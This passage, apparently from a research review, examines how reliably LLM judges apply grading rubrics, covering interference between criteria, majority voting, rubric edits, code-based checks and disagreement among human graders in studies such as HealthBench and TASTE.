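Fifty-seven general rules are an extreme case, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of inconsistency with rubrics of ordinary length in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They tested Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's medical conversations, with at most ten criteria per answer. It gave the same verdict in separate and joint calls on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched on only 36% of answers. Ten independent verdicts with that agreement rate would all match about 30% of the time, so the changes seem to be spread over many answers. When the researchers repeated the same call, each of their four judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

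Changes that should make no difference also changed the judges' ratings. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the criteria on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions graded from 0 to 4, all of Qwen3-14B's ratings stayed the same for only 26% of answers. When they added criteria from unrelated conversations, all of Qwen3-32B's original ratings stayed the same for 20% of answers.

Ratings on a scale were unstable even with short rubrics. On FLASK, a test with three criteria rated from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave the same rating in separate and joint calls 70% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 88.7% for yes/no verdicts, because a five-point scale offers more ways to differ. On ResearchQA, the average difference between separate and joint ratings grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

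Interference between criteria can lower scores as well as raise them. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer about business ethics that cited no source. When it graded each criterion separately, it gave comprehension and factual support 3 out of 5 each. When it graded them in one call, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2. One possible cause is that the judge writes its analysis of each criterion after reading its analyses of the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues measured the model's attention in ten examples and found that analyses of later criteria drew heavily on earlier ones. That fits the halo effect that one-criterion calls are meant to prevent, though attention measurements don't prove what caused a verdict.

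Their remedy is to train the judge, when it rates several criteria in one call, to analyse each criterion as it would if it saw only that one. After this training, the agreement between Qwen3-8B's separate and joint ratings on ResearchQA rose from 77% to 91%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench.

The results also show why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1 more often (77.3%) than its separate verdicts did (72.9%). Training made the joint verdicts more like the separate ones, and the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, but these results don't show that the judge became more accurate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that related criteria can sometimes give the judge useful context.

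### One criterion per call or several

Pan, Lin and colleagues used a labeled sample of RUBRICEVAL's items to test whether judges are more accurate when they check one criterion per call or the whole list at once. When it reasoned before its verdict, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole list. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. Reasoning added about 7 to 9 points under either procedure.

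The comparison is biased towards separate calls, because the benchmark keeps only criteria on which four judges disagreed when they graded whole lists. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, and its one-criterion verdicts helped set the labels for the easy items. Qwen2.5-32B was not used in the labelling, so its 7.5-point difference is better evidence, though the choice of items may still inflate it.

The choice of procedure can matter as much as the choice of judge. Pan, Lin and colleagues had three judges grade the same model's answers on another test of instruction following. When the judges graded the whole list of criteria in one call without reasoning, GPT-4o gave the model 80% and GPT-5.1 gave it 55%. When they graded one criterion per call with reasoning, their scores ranged only from 62% to 74%.

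RuVerBench's human labels allow a cleaner comparison. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested six judges on a fifth of the items, with two to five criteria in each call. On research reports, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding transcripts, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two criteria and 35 with five. The transcripts are much longer than the reports, and a judge given several criteria has to find the evidence for all of them in a single pass.

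This helps explain why the RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that one call with the whole rubric generally worked best. They mostly graded much shorter texts and compared total scores, in which errors on different criteria can cancel out. Joint calls may be good enough for scoring essays, but the extra calls are probably worth the money for long transcripts or when a single verdict matters.

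### Strict and flexible instructions

The same researchers tested two additions to the prompt: a strict instruction to pass a criterion only if the answer met it explicitly and completely, and a flexible instruction to accept equivalent wording. On reports, neither changed any judge's score by more than 4 points. On coding transcripts, the strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible instruction lowered the scores of five of the six judges.

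A stricter instruction makes a judge require more evidence before it counts a criterion as met. This helps a judge that accepts partial evidence and hurts one that already requires too much, so no single wording suits every judge. The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but the coding sample is too small to establish this. It has about 169 items, of which only around 29 are unmet if the sample matches the full set. One category probably contains three unmet items, and one more mistake on those would lower the overall score by about 4 points. The trial of several criteria per call has the same weakness. GPT-OSS-120B apparently gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four, which is more likely to be noise than a real reversal. The very large losses at four and five criteria are less likely to be noise, because they appeared in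 every judge.

### What repeated voting removes

A developer can also ask the same question several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is independently right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. Voting reduces random error on a criterion the judge usually gets right, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% when $p=0.8$. But when the judge makes a systematic error and is usually wrong, voting makes that error more likely, lowering accuracy from 20% to 10% when $p=0.2$.

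RuVerBench measured both effects. On reports, voting over three to nine calls raised judges' scores by at most 1.2 points. On coding transcripts, the largest gain was 4.5 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and most of the improvement came with the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with a single call, but 3.6 points lower with nine.

To find out why, RuVerBench sorted the coding criteria by how often GPT-OSS-120B got them right in nine runs. It was usually right on 80.2% of them and usually wrong on 19.8%. On the second group, adding votes lowered accuracy because it removed the occasional lucky verdict. A single call was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of seven 2.4%. A majority of nine was never right, by definition, because the same nine runs decided the groups.

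A developer can estimate an upper limit on the gain from voting without any labels, by running the judge twice and measuring how often the verdicts differ. Suppose a single call judges a criterion correctly with probability $p$. When $p$ is at least one half, voting can add at most $1-p$, which is never more than $2p(1-p)$, the probability that two calls disagree. When $p$ is below one half, voting adds nothing. Averaged over all criteria, the gain in plain accuracy therefore can't exceed the rate at which two runs disagree. Yu and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict when rerun at least 98% of the time, so voting could raise their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. For GPT-5 mini in Tkachenko and colleagues' runs, which agreed on 97.2% of criteria, the limit is 2.8 points.

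## Trials of clearer rubrics, code checks and tools

Majority voting doesn't correct mistakes that a judge makes consistently, so correcting them requires changing the criteria or how the judge checks them. Researchers have tried adding detail to rubrics, rewriting unclear clauses, and using programs for some of the checks. The gains are clearest on criteria that a program can check, such as a word limit, while results are mixed on criteria about meaning.

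### What more detailed instructions add

In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), detailed grading instructions seemed to matter little. The study had judges score texts from eight public datasets with three prompts. The first asked only for a quality score, the second named a criterion such as coherence, and the third also defined the criterion and described each score level. Naming the criterion raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and people's from 0.414 to 0.468, but the added detail in the third prompt raised it only to 0.469. That detail helped a smaller model, Llama 3 8B (0.294 to 0.352), and hurt another, Phi-3 Medium (0.367 to 0.334).

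The human rubrics in RubricBench had a much larger effect, probably more because of their content than because the models were better. A RubricBench rubric states what one particular request needs, whereas a definition of coherence gives a model little new information. Better models can't explain the whole effect, because even GPT-4o-mini, which also dates from 2024, did 27 points better with the human rubrics than with its own.

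In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested which rubric edits improve agreement between human and model graders. They used school essays and answers to detailed instructions, which people had already scored with the original rubrics. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B then graded the same texts with the original rubrics and with edited versions. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order pairs of texts and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

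GPT-4o's essay grades agreed most with human scores on every criterion when it graded one criterion per call and was given extra context and three sample essays with high, medium and low human scores. For word choice in one set of essays, tau was 0.439 with all the criteria in one call, 0.452 with separate calls, and 0.554 with separate calls plus the context and samples. Llama's results were less consistent. On the same set, the context and samples significantly lowered its agreement with human scores on three of the five criteria.

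On instruction following, separate calls raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464, because the model was heavily biased towards "yes" in joint calls. Adding examples raised it only to 0.471. The examples came from other instructions with different yes/no questions, so the judge probably learned little from them about the criteria it had to apply.

Splitting a rubric into separate criteria did not always improve agreement. GPT-4o matched people's overall scores for instruction following (0.536) better than their answers on individual criteria. Both judges are now old. Huynh and colleagues edited whole rubrics, so their results don't show whether it matters which clauses an editor clarifies.

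### Rewriting the clauses on which judges disagree

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested that in *Agreement Without Alignment*, after fixing their hypotheses and statistical tests in a dated protocol. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first graded a development set clause by clause. For each quality in a rubric, Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most contested ones, up to half the clauses and never more than five. It saw the items the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. Where possible, each new clause came with examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

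Almost any edit might help by adding examples or context, so in a control condition the same editor rewrote clauses drawn at random from the rest. The editor changed 23 clauses in each condition. The judges then graded new items from SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (chat dialogues).

| Dataset | Agreement between judges, contested clauses rewritten vs original rubric | Agreement between judges, contested vs random clauses rewritten | Agreement with people, contested clauses rewritten vs original rubric |
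|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns of figures show changes in Krippendorff's alpha. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its figures can't be compared across rows. Only the two SummEval increases met the standard Han and Kim set in advance. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses barely changed consensus on the summaries, so the choice of clauses mattered there.

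Agreement with people did not detectably change on any dataset. For SummEval, the 95% interval runs from −0.037 to +0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible. The fall on HealthBench is not significant after correction for the nine planned tests. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the items and none of them came with examples. On all three datasets, agreement was slightly lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing the random ones, though chance could explain each difference.

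The water notices show how judges can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose a rubric says that a notice must cause "no needless alarm". Three judges pass Notice A, and two fail it because the advice to fill jugs might worry tenants, so four of the ten pairs of judges agree. If the editor rewrites the clause to forbid any hint of a shortage, all five judges fail the notice and every pair agrees. But if the property managers consider the advice harmless, the number of correct verdicts has dropped from three to none. Rewriting the clause to allow such advice would have made all five correct. The editor can tell from the judges' split that the clause has two readings, but not which one the managers meant.

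Han and Kim compared people's judgments with the panel's combined score, which already averages out much of the scatter between judges, so reducing that scatter further could add little to the measured agreement. Agreement could have risen a lot only if the interpretation the judges shared had moved closer to people's.

This may explain why examples helped in one study and not the other. Huynh and colleagues used sample essays with human scores, while the examples in the October trial showed only what the judges already agreed on. Automatic rule revision and consistency training have the same weakness when they reward agreement without human labels. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

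Clear wording doesn't prevent every execution error. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions, and the rubric defines failure as "not met". In a trial run, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response asked such questions and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

### Turning criteria into programs

A program applies its rule the same way every time. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate each criterion into a Python function that scores an answer. A model writes the functions once for a whole dataset, and they then run on every answer without calling a judge. The code can include conditions that a weighted list of criteria can't express. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, it can reward alternatives to penicillin and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin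 without a warning.

Dhole and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each write three versions, two of which could call text-processing tools. They compared the nine versions with Qwen3-30B applying the written criteria, and with GPT-5.5 choosing between answers directly. The table shows preference accuracy on medical answers (HealthBench), arguments (ArgQuality) and general chatbot answers (HelpSteer).

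| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B, written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Programs, average of nine | 48% | 80% | 66% |
| Programs, best of nine | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The fastest version took about 0.009 seconds per query, compared with 1.7 seconds for Qwen. The best-of-nine row overstates how well the programs would do in practice, because a different version came first on each dataset and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to pick. On average, the programs did slightly better than Qwen on two datasets and worse on HealthBench, where neither method was much better than guessing. Some of the code was also faulty. For example, one of Claude's functions declared a maximum of 20 points, although its parts added up to 19.

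The criteria were broad qualities such as cogency and emotional appeal. A program can't assess cogency directly, so it relies on measurable signs such as readability or certain words. Its 91% accuracy in choosing the preferred argument therefore doesn't show that it assessed cogency correctly, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy on individual criteria. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to produce these signs without the qualities they are meant to indicate.

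A program could count the words in the water notices and find the telephone number without error. A search for "jugs" would detect the advice on storing water in both notices, but would miss the same advice worded as "keep a few full bottles in the kitchen". The false warning is even harder to detect, because the program would have to compare what the notice means with what the manager said.

Han and Kim had also planned to check some criteria with code. They gave their editor model four ready-made checks, for repetition, cut-off endings, leftover formatting and overlap with the source text. The editor matched none of the 75 clauses in the three rubrics to a check. A larger set of checks would probably have matched some, but most of the rubrics' requirements concern content.

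### Judges that gather evidence

Judges with tools can count with a program and assess the remaining criteria by reading. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), tools also let judges look up facts, search long logs and tables for evidence, and test whether something works by running it.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes ReVeR, a system of two small trained models. One writes a rubric from the request alone, and the other grades each answer separately. For each criterion, the grader decides whether a computation can settle it. If so, it writes a short Python program and bases its verdict on the output. It can run up to three programs per answer, so it can try to fix one that fails.

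One RubricBench request required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Answer A contained 16 and Answer B contained 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM, a larger model that judges only by reading, both included this requirement in their rubrics. ReVeR counted the letter with a program and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM chose B every time, regardless of answer order, so it made an execution error on a clear criterion.

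ReVeR also did better than Rubric-ARM on larger sets of such requests. It picked the right answer in 83.3% of pairs from IFEval and 75.9% of pairs from IFBench, two tests built from instructions that a program can check, compared with 70.8% and 65.9% for Rubric-ARM. On ordinary chat pairs from another benchmark, ReVeR scored 85.4%, behind Rubric-ARM (89.4%) and the best of the much larger models that judge by reading alone (95.3%).

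Access to tools doesn't account for the whole gain. ReVeR's base model, with the same tools but no special training, scored 70.7% and 61.9% on the two instruction tests, no better than Rubric-ARM. Training improved both the rubrics and the grading, and these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

Tools helped much less with criteria that require judgement. ReVeR sorts its criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. In about 41% of pairs across all the benchmarks, the two answers met the same number of hard rules. In those pairs, the right answer scored higher on the principles only 58–59% of the time, not far above chance, though such pairs may be harder to judge.

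Better tools could still remove some of the errors on RubricBench, such as those that Sun and colleagues traced to unchecked calculations or code that has to be run. They would not help a judge in this way on the pairs that came down to personal taste.

### Marking binding and optional criteria

Zhang and colleagues also suggested marking criteria as binding or optional, or giving them weights, to fix the errors they saw with human rubrics. They didn't test this, and their four examples suggest that marks alone would fix only some of the errors. Marks would settle the case about placing planets, where only one answer supplied the required function, but not the screenplay case, where each answer broke an essential requirement, or the hydration case, where both answers met every criterion. The database case needed a clear criterion about infeasible work.

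Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Not All Criteria Matter*. They kept RubricBench's human rubrics, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite give a verdict on each criterion, and changed only the weights a program used to add up the verdicts. With half credit for ties, accuracy was 77.1% with equal weights and 78.2% when GPT-4.1 sorted the criteria into broad levels of importance.

Their own method reached 79.5%. GPT-4.1 compares the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and selects the one that matters more for the request. The program then calculates weights whose ratios fit those comparisons as closely as possible. A rubric with five criteria takes 20 comparisons, or 40 if the first set is so inconsistent that the model has to repeat it.

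These gains are small, about 13 and 28 of the 1,147 pairs. The larger one may also be slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark. More importantly, a model estimated how important each criterion was, and the people who wrote the rubrics might have ranked the criteria differently. Weights also don't make a criterion binding, since several minor criteria can still outweigh a major one.

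ReVeR's scoring does put hard rules first. If $h$ is the number of hard rules an answer meets and $\bar q$ is its average score on the principles, from 0 to 100, then

$$\text{score}=h+\frac{\bar q}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so good style can't make up for a broken hard rule. An answer that meets three hard rules and averages 10 on the principles scores 3.10, while one that meets two and averages 100 scores 2.99. But ReVeR writes its own rubrics, so its results don't show what such marks would add to human-written rubrics.

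Weights are also less reliable for the harder comparisons. Pan and colleagues took people's own scores from HUMAINE, allowed each of the four criteria to count for between 20% and 40% of the total, and named a winner only if every permitted weighting agreed. This settled 756 comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, but the result contradicted the person's overall preference in 3.9% of them, compared with 0.9% where there was no conflict. In MultiPref, they inferred each person's weights from up to four of that person's earlier choices. The inferred weights gave the wrong winner in 16 of the 106 newly settled comparisons in which the person had a preference.

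Marking criteria as optional could also help by giving less weight to less reliable verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same research reports, the models agreed on 74% of the "nice-to-have" criteria and 81% of the more important ones. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related argument that verdicts on tone or helpfulness are less certain than verdicts on format or length, yet count just as much when criteria are weighted equally.

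None of these studies directly tested the RubricBench proposal. In a direct test, the rubric writers would mark the binding criteria and state what should happen when both answers break one. Researchers would then run the same judges with and without the marks.

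## Measurements of disagreement among human graders

Clearer rubrics and better tools can correct a judge's mistakes, but no judge can agree with two people who give opposite verdicts. How closely a judge can match human preferences therefore depends on how often people disagree, and on whether they would still disagree after a second reading or with more information. The largest set of evidence comes from medicine. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement by reanalysing 60,896 yes/no verdicts from 186 physicians, which OpenAI had used to test HealthBench's grader.

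### Physicians, criteria and the residual

Each case in this dataset pairs one chatbot answer with one criterion. The physicians who graded these cases disagreed with each other on 22.5% of them. The rate varied by theme, from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for seeking context.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that attributes the overall variance of the verdicts (how much they differ from one another) to three sources.

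| Source | Share of variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because most physicians passed a similar proportion of answers. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disputes by only 0.06 percentage points. But this share measures only general leniency. If one physician is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about hedging, and another does the opposite, they may pass the same number of answers and still disagree often. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. How physicians interpret particular criteria therefore seems to matter more than how strict they are overall.

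The 15.8% attributed to the criterion partly reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet, which needn't cause disagreement. In separate models of the disputes, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance. Criteria that call for a value judgment drew somewhat more disputes than factual ones. The wording and length of the texts together explained only about 1% of the variance.

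Medical specialty also explained little of the disagreement. A language model sorted the conversations into 26 specialties, and none of the 300 comparisons between two specialties showed a significant difference. Physicians also disagreed about as often when they graded within their own field. This last result is weak evidence, because the researchers had to infer each physician's field from the cases that physician had graded.

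### What the 82% contains

The residual is 81.8% of the variation in verdicts, not 81.8% of the disagreement. The model has no term for the individual answer, so differences between answers go into the residual even when every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it.

The published figures allow a rough correction. For yes/no verdicts, the variance among people grading the same case is half the probability that two of them disagree. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, and the total variance is 0.18, so disagreement within cases accounts for

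$$\frac{0.22/2}{0.18}\approx 61\%$$

of the variance. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves at most 59 points of the residual. The other 23 points or more come from real differences between answers, on which the physicians agreed.

The 59 points still include both opinions that a physician would repeat and verdicts that the same physician would change on another day. Nobody can separate the two with these data because no physician graded the same case twice.

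The results are also hard to interpret because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. Nearly every dispute is therefore one against one, which could mean that the profession is evenly divided or that one physician has an unusual view. Agreement is ambiguous too, because two physicians will often agree by chance on a case that divides the profession.

By the reasoning used for MT-Bench, an ideal judge could match a single physician's verdict somewhere between 78% and 87% of the time. This limit is too uncertain to support what Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, that GPT-4.1's modest score as HealthBench's grader reflects disagreement among physicians more than a weakness of the model.

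Physicians' disputes are also hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict them from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their model ranked the disputed one higher only 58% of the time. A method based on the meaning of the whole text did no better than guessing. Disputes were most common for answers of middling quality, but this is partly circular, because they measured quality by the share of physicians who passed the answer, and there is little room for dispute when nearly everyone passes it. A developer who wants to know which cases people dispute probably has to pay for more human grades.

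### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The kind of uncertainty in a conversation did make a clear difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 711 of the conversations by whether their uncertainty was reducible, meaning that the user left something out or wrote ambiguously, or irreducible, meaning that medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
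|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55 and roughly doubled the rate. Medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), though a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

These results weaken, but don't refute, the claim that the error remaining in LLM judges is irreducible. If better-specified conversations lowered the rate in the last row to 13.2%, disputes across the three groups would fall from 19% of cases to 13%, or by almost a third. Borgohain and Mariathas give more weight to the finding that the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that the ceiling is largely structural. But the 3.4% measures how well the labels predict which individual cases physicians will dispute,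 and they predict this poorly because physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information. A large share of the disputes could still be avoidable.

The one-third estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disputes. The researchers did not randomly remove information from conversations, and the reported odds ratio matches the raw rates, with no adjustment for the criterion being graded. If physicians graded the incomplete conversations on more contentious criteria, such as whether the chatbot should have asked for more context, supplying the missing information would reduce disagreement by less than estimated.

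"Irreducible" refers here only to medical uncertainty, a narrower meaning than it has in debates about judges. Doctors who don't know whether a treatment works may still agree that an answer admits this honestly, and they may disagree about whether an answer is blunt enough even when they know what is wrong with the patient. Physicians disputed 13% of cases in conversations with no medical uncertainty, so something else must cause those disputes, such as different readings of a criterion, different standards or careless grading. Some of these causes can be removed, but others may not be removable.

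Adding missing details to a question can also stop it from testing what it was meant to test. Suppose a parent asks for a dose of fever medicine without giving the child's age, and the chatbot replies with a range of doses. One physician passes the answer as helpful and another fails it as unsafe. Adding the age to the question would probably settle the dispute, but the conversation would no longer test whether the chatbot asks for it. The rubric's author could instead settle the dispute by stating whether a good answer must ask for the age.

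### Professional work and research proposals

HealthBench's graders judge one criterion at a time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts from the relevant occupation instead rank finished pieces of work by overall quality, without knowing who or what produced them. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, so the researchers also trained a model to do the grading. On the 220 publicly released tasks, this model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

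If few of the comparisons were ties, an ideal judge could match an individual expert between 71% and 82% of the time, so the grader would be 5 to 16 points below the best possible rate. The five-point gap between the grader and an expert may therefore understate how much room the grader has to improve. OpenAI published these figures in October 2025, and a grader built on a newer model may do better.

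The gap is wider in a test of research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can predict which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers will prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human label on 60% of the 92 pairs in the final test, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

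The table sets these results beside two that use a similarly matched human reference.

| Task | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations in chatbot responses (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 89% | 87% |
| Research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 77% | 60% |
| Long research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71–78% | 66% |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 66% |

Disagreement among people cannot by itself explain the 17-point gap between judges and people on research proposals, unless the human estimate is badly wrong. If that disagreement were the only limit on judges, they would do about as well as people on every task.

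### How solid the TASTE figures are

The 77% figure is an estimate, because many pairs contain proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. For each such pair, Baig and colleagues took one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might mark more harshly, so Baig and colleagues think the method slightly underestimates agreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

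Other choices probably pushed the estimate up. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the labelling researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They checked these filters by measuring agreement in the same data. They also removed pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times. When they made most of these removals at random instead, estimated agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Each label comes from a single person. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another 27, so a judge's score depends heavily on how well it predicts those two people's labels.

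The models' scores are even less certain. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60%. The 19 models in the study averaged 52% and ranged from 41% to 60%, so the results look much like guessing.

Some results suggest real ability, however. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about four correct choices on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, fewer than guessing would usually produce.

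Baig and colleagues trace this weakness to an execution error. Under the rubric, the researchers were to judge the ideas in the proposals rather than how well they answered the question, because all the proposals answered it well enough. The models had the same rubric, but 42% of their explanations on same-question pairs relied on the question, compared with 5% on other pairs. Hiding the question from the models raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but judges in other tests have made the same error of applying a different standard from the one they were given.

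The models' scores also depended on the prompt. Fable 5 scored 46% without the rubric and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' scores and comments to the rubric raised the score of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, from 59% to 66%, but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, which is a poor way to learn what makes a proposal good.

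Newer models did no better. Of the nine models in the study that came out after Fable 5, the best scored 59%, and the newest, Claude Opus 5, scored 51%.

The human graders had an advantage because they discussed the proposals in pairs before giving their final scores, while the models had no discussion stage. In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the study therefore didn't show that models are worse than researchers. One of the study's authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the human graders spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that either they or the models had been able to form a considered opinion.

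### Why the researchers disagreed

Before any discussion, two researchers who scored proposals for the same question preferred the same one only 53% of the time. At that level of agreement, even an ideal judge would match an individual researcher at most 62% of the time. The 77% on the final test therefore applies to a selected set of clear cases, and the limits for a judge choosing among ordinary proposals would be much lower.

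Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
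| They valued importance, feasibility or novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Careless reading accounts for 17% of the disagreements, and unclear or missing information for another 20%. Only 21% are plainly differences of taste. Researchers' different expectations about a technique don't fit any of these groups. An experiment might eventually show who was right, but nobody can put the result into a rubric before running it.

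More than a third of the disagreement appears to have been avoidable, but comparing scores between the two pairs of researchers doesn't confirm this. If the discussions within each pair had corrected many mistakes, agreement between the pairs should have risen. Across all levels of confidence, it was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. Perhaps each pair settled on a view that the other did not share.

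Among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before the discussions to 68% after them. This gain is uncertain because there were only 76 such comparisons before and 65 after, which gives the nine-point rise a margin of error of about 16 points. Filtering for large differences in score had a more consistent effect. Among the confident judgments made after discussion, it raised agreement from 68% to 83% on pairs from the same question and from 64% to 79% on pairs from different questions.

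### When the same person changes their mind

Some disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. Jackson and colleagues (2017), cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, had pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, in which cells look abnormal but not cancerous, the pathologists repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. An earlier study of breast biopsies found 48% agreement for atypia and 75% overall. If those figures are comparable, pathologists agree with one another about atypia almost as often as they repeat their own diagnoses, and most of their disagreement comes from individual inconsistency.

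Borgohain and Mariathas suggest on this basis that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual. That would mean a physician who graded the same cases again would reverse 6% to 12% of the verdicts. Two different physicians disagree on 22%, so inconsistency would account for about a quarter to just over half of all the disagreement. But the estimate is a guess that extrapolates from the hardest biopsies to yes/no questions about chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas call for a direct test in which physicians grade the same cases in two sessions.

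A grader who finds two answers almost equally good may choose either one on a given day, so a reversed verdict isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Careless mistakes can also repeat, for example when a grader misunderstands a criterion the same way both times.

### A design that would separate the causes

The water-supply notices show why the cause of a disagreement matters. Suppose the three managers who chose Notice B had different reasons. One overlooked the warning about unsafe water. Another saw it but thought it might be true, because the brief didn't say whether the water would be safe. The third knew the warning was false but cared more about the missing telephone number. A second reading might change the first manager's vote, one more sentence in the brief might change the second manager's, and only the third manager's vote reflects a difference of taste.

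Researchers could separate these causes by having the same people grade the same items twice, several weeks apart, so that few remember their first answers. Let $d$ be the rate at which two people disagree and $r$ the rate at which one person reverses a verdict. If person $i$ would pass a given answer with probability $q_i$, then, averaged over the items,

$$d=r+2\,\text{Var}(q_i)$$

where the variance measures how much people's lasting views of the same answer differ. If physicians disagree with each other on 22% of cases and reverse themselves on 10%, inconsistency accounts for 10 of the 22 points and lasting differences for the other 12.

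Estimating the lasting differences between graders requires only two graders per case, as long as each grades the case twice. With 1,000 cases, or 4,000 verdicts, the estimate would have a margin of error of about three points. OpenAI collected fifteen times as many verdicts for HealthBench. Researchers would need many more graders per case to estimate the agreement ceiling as well.

To measure the effect of missing information, the researchers would pick half the items at random and add what the original leaves out, such as the child's age or a statement that the tap water is safe. If lasting differences between graders are smaller on those items, the added information caused the reduction. The HealthBench analysis lacks this random choice, so its incomplete conversations may also differ from the others in topic and criteria.

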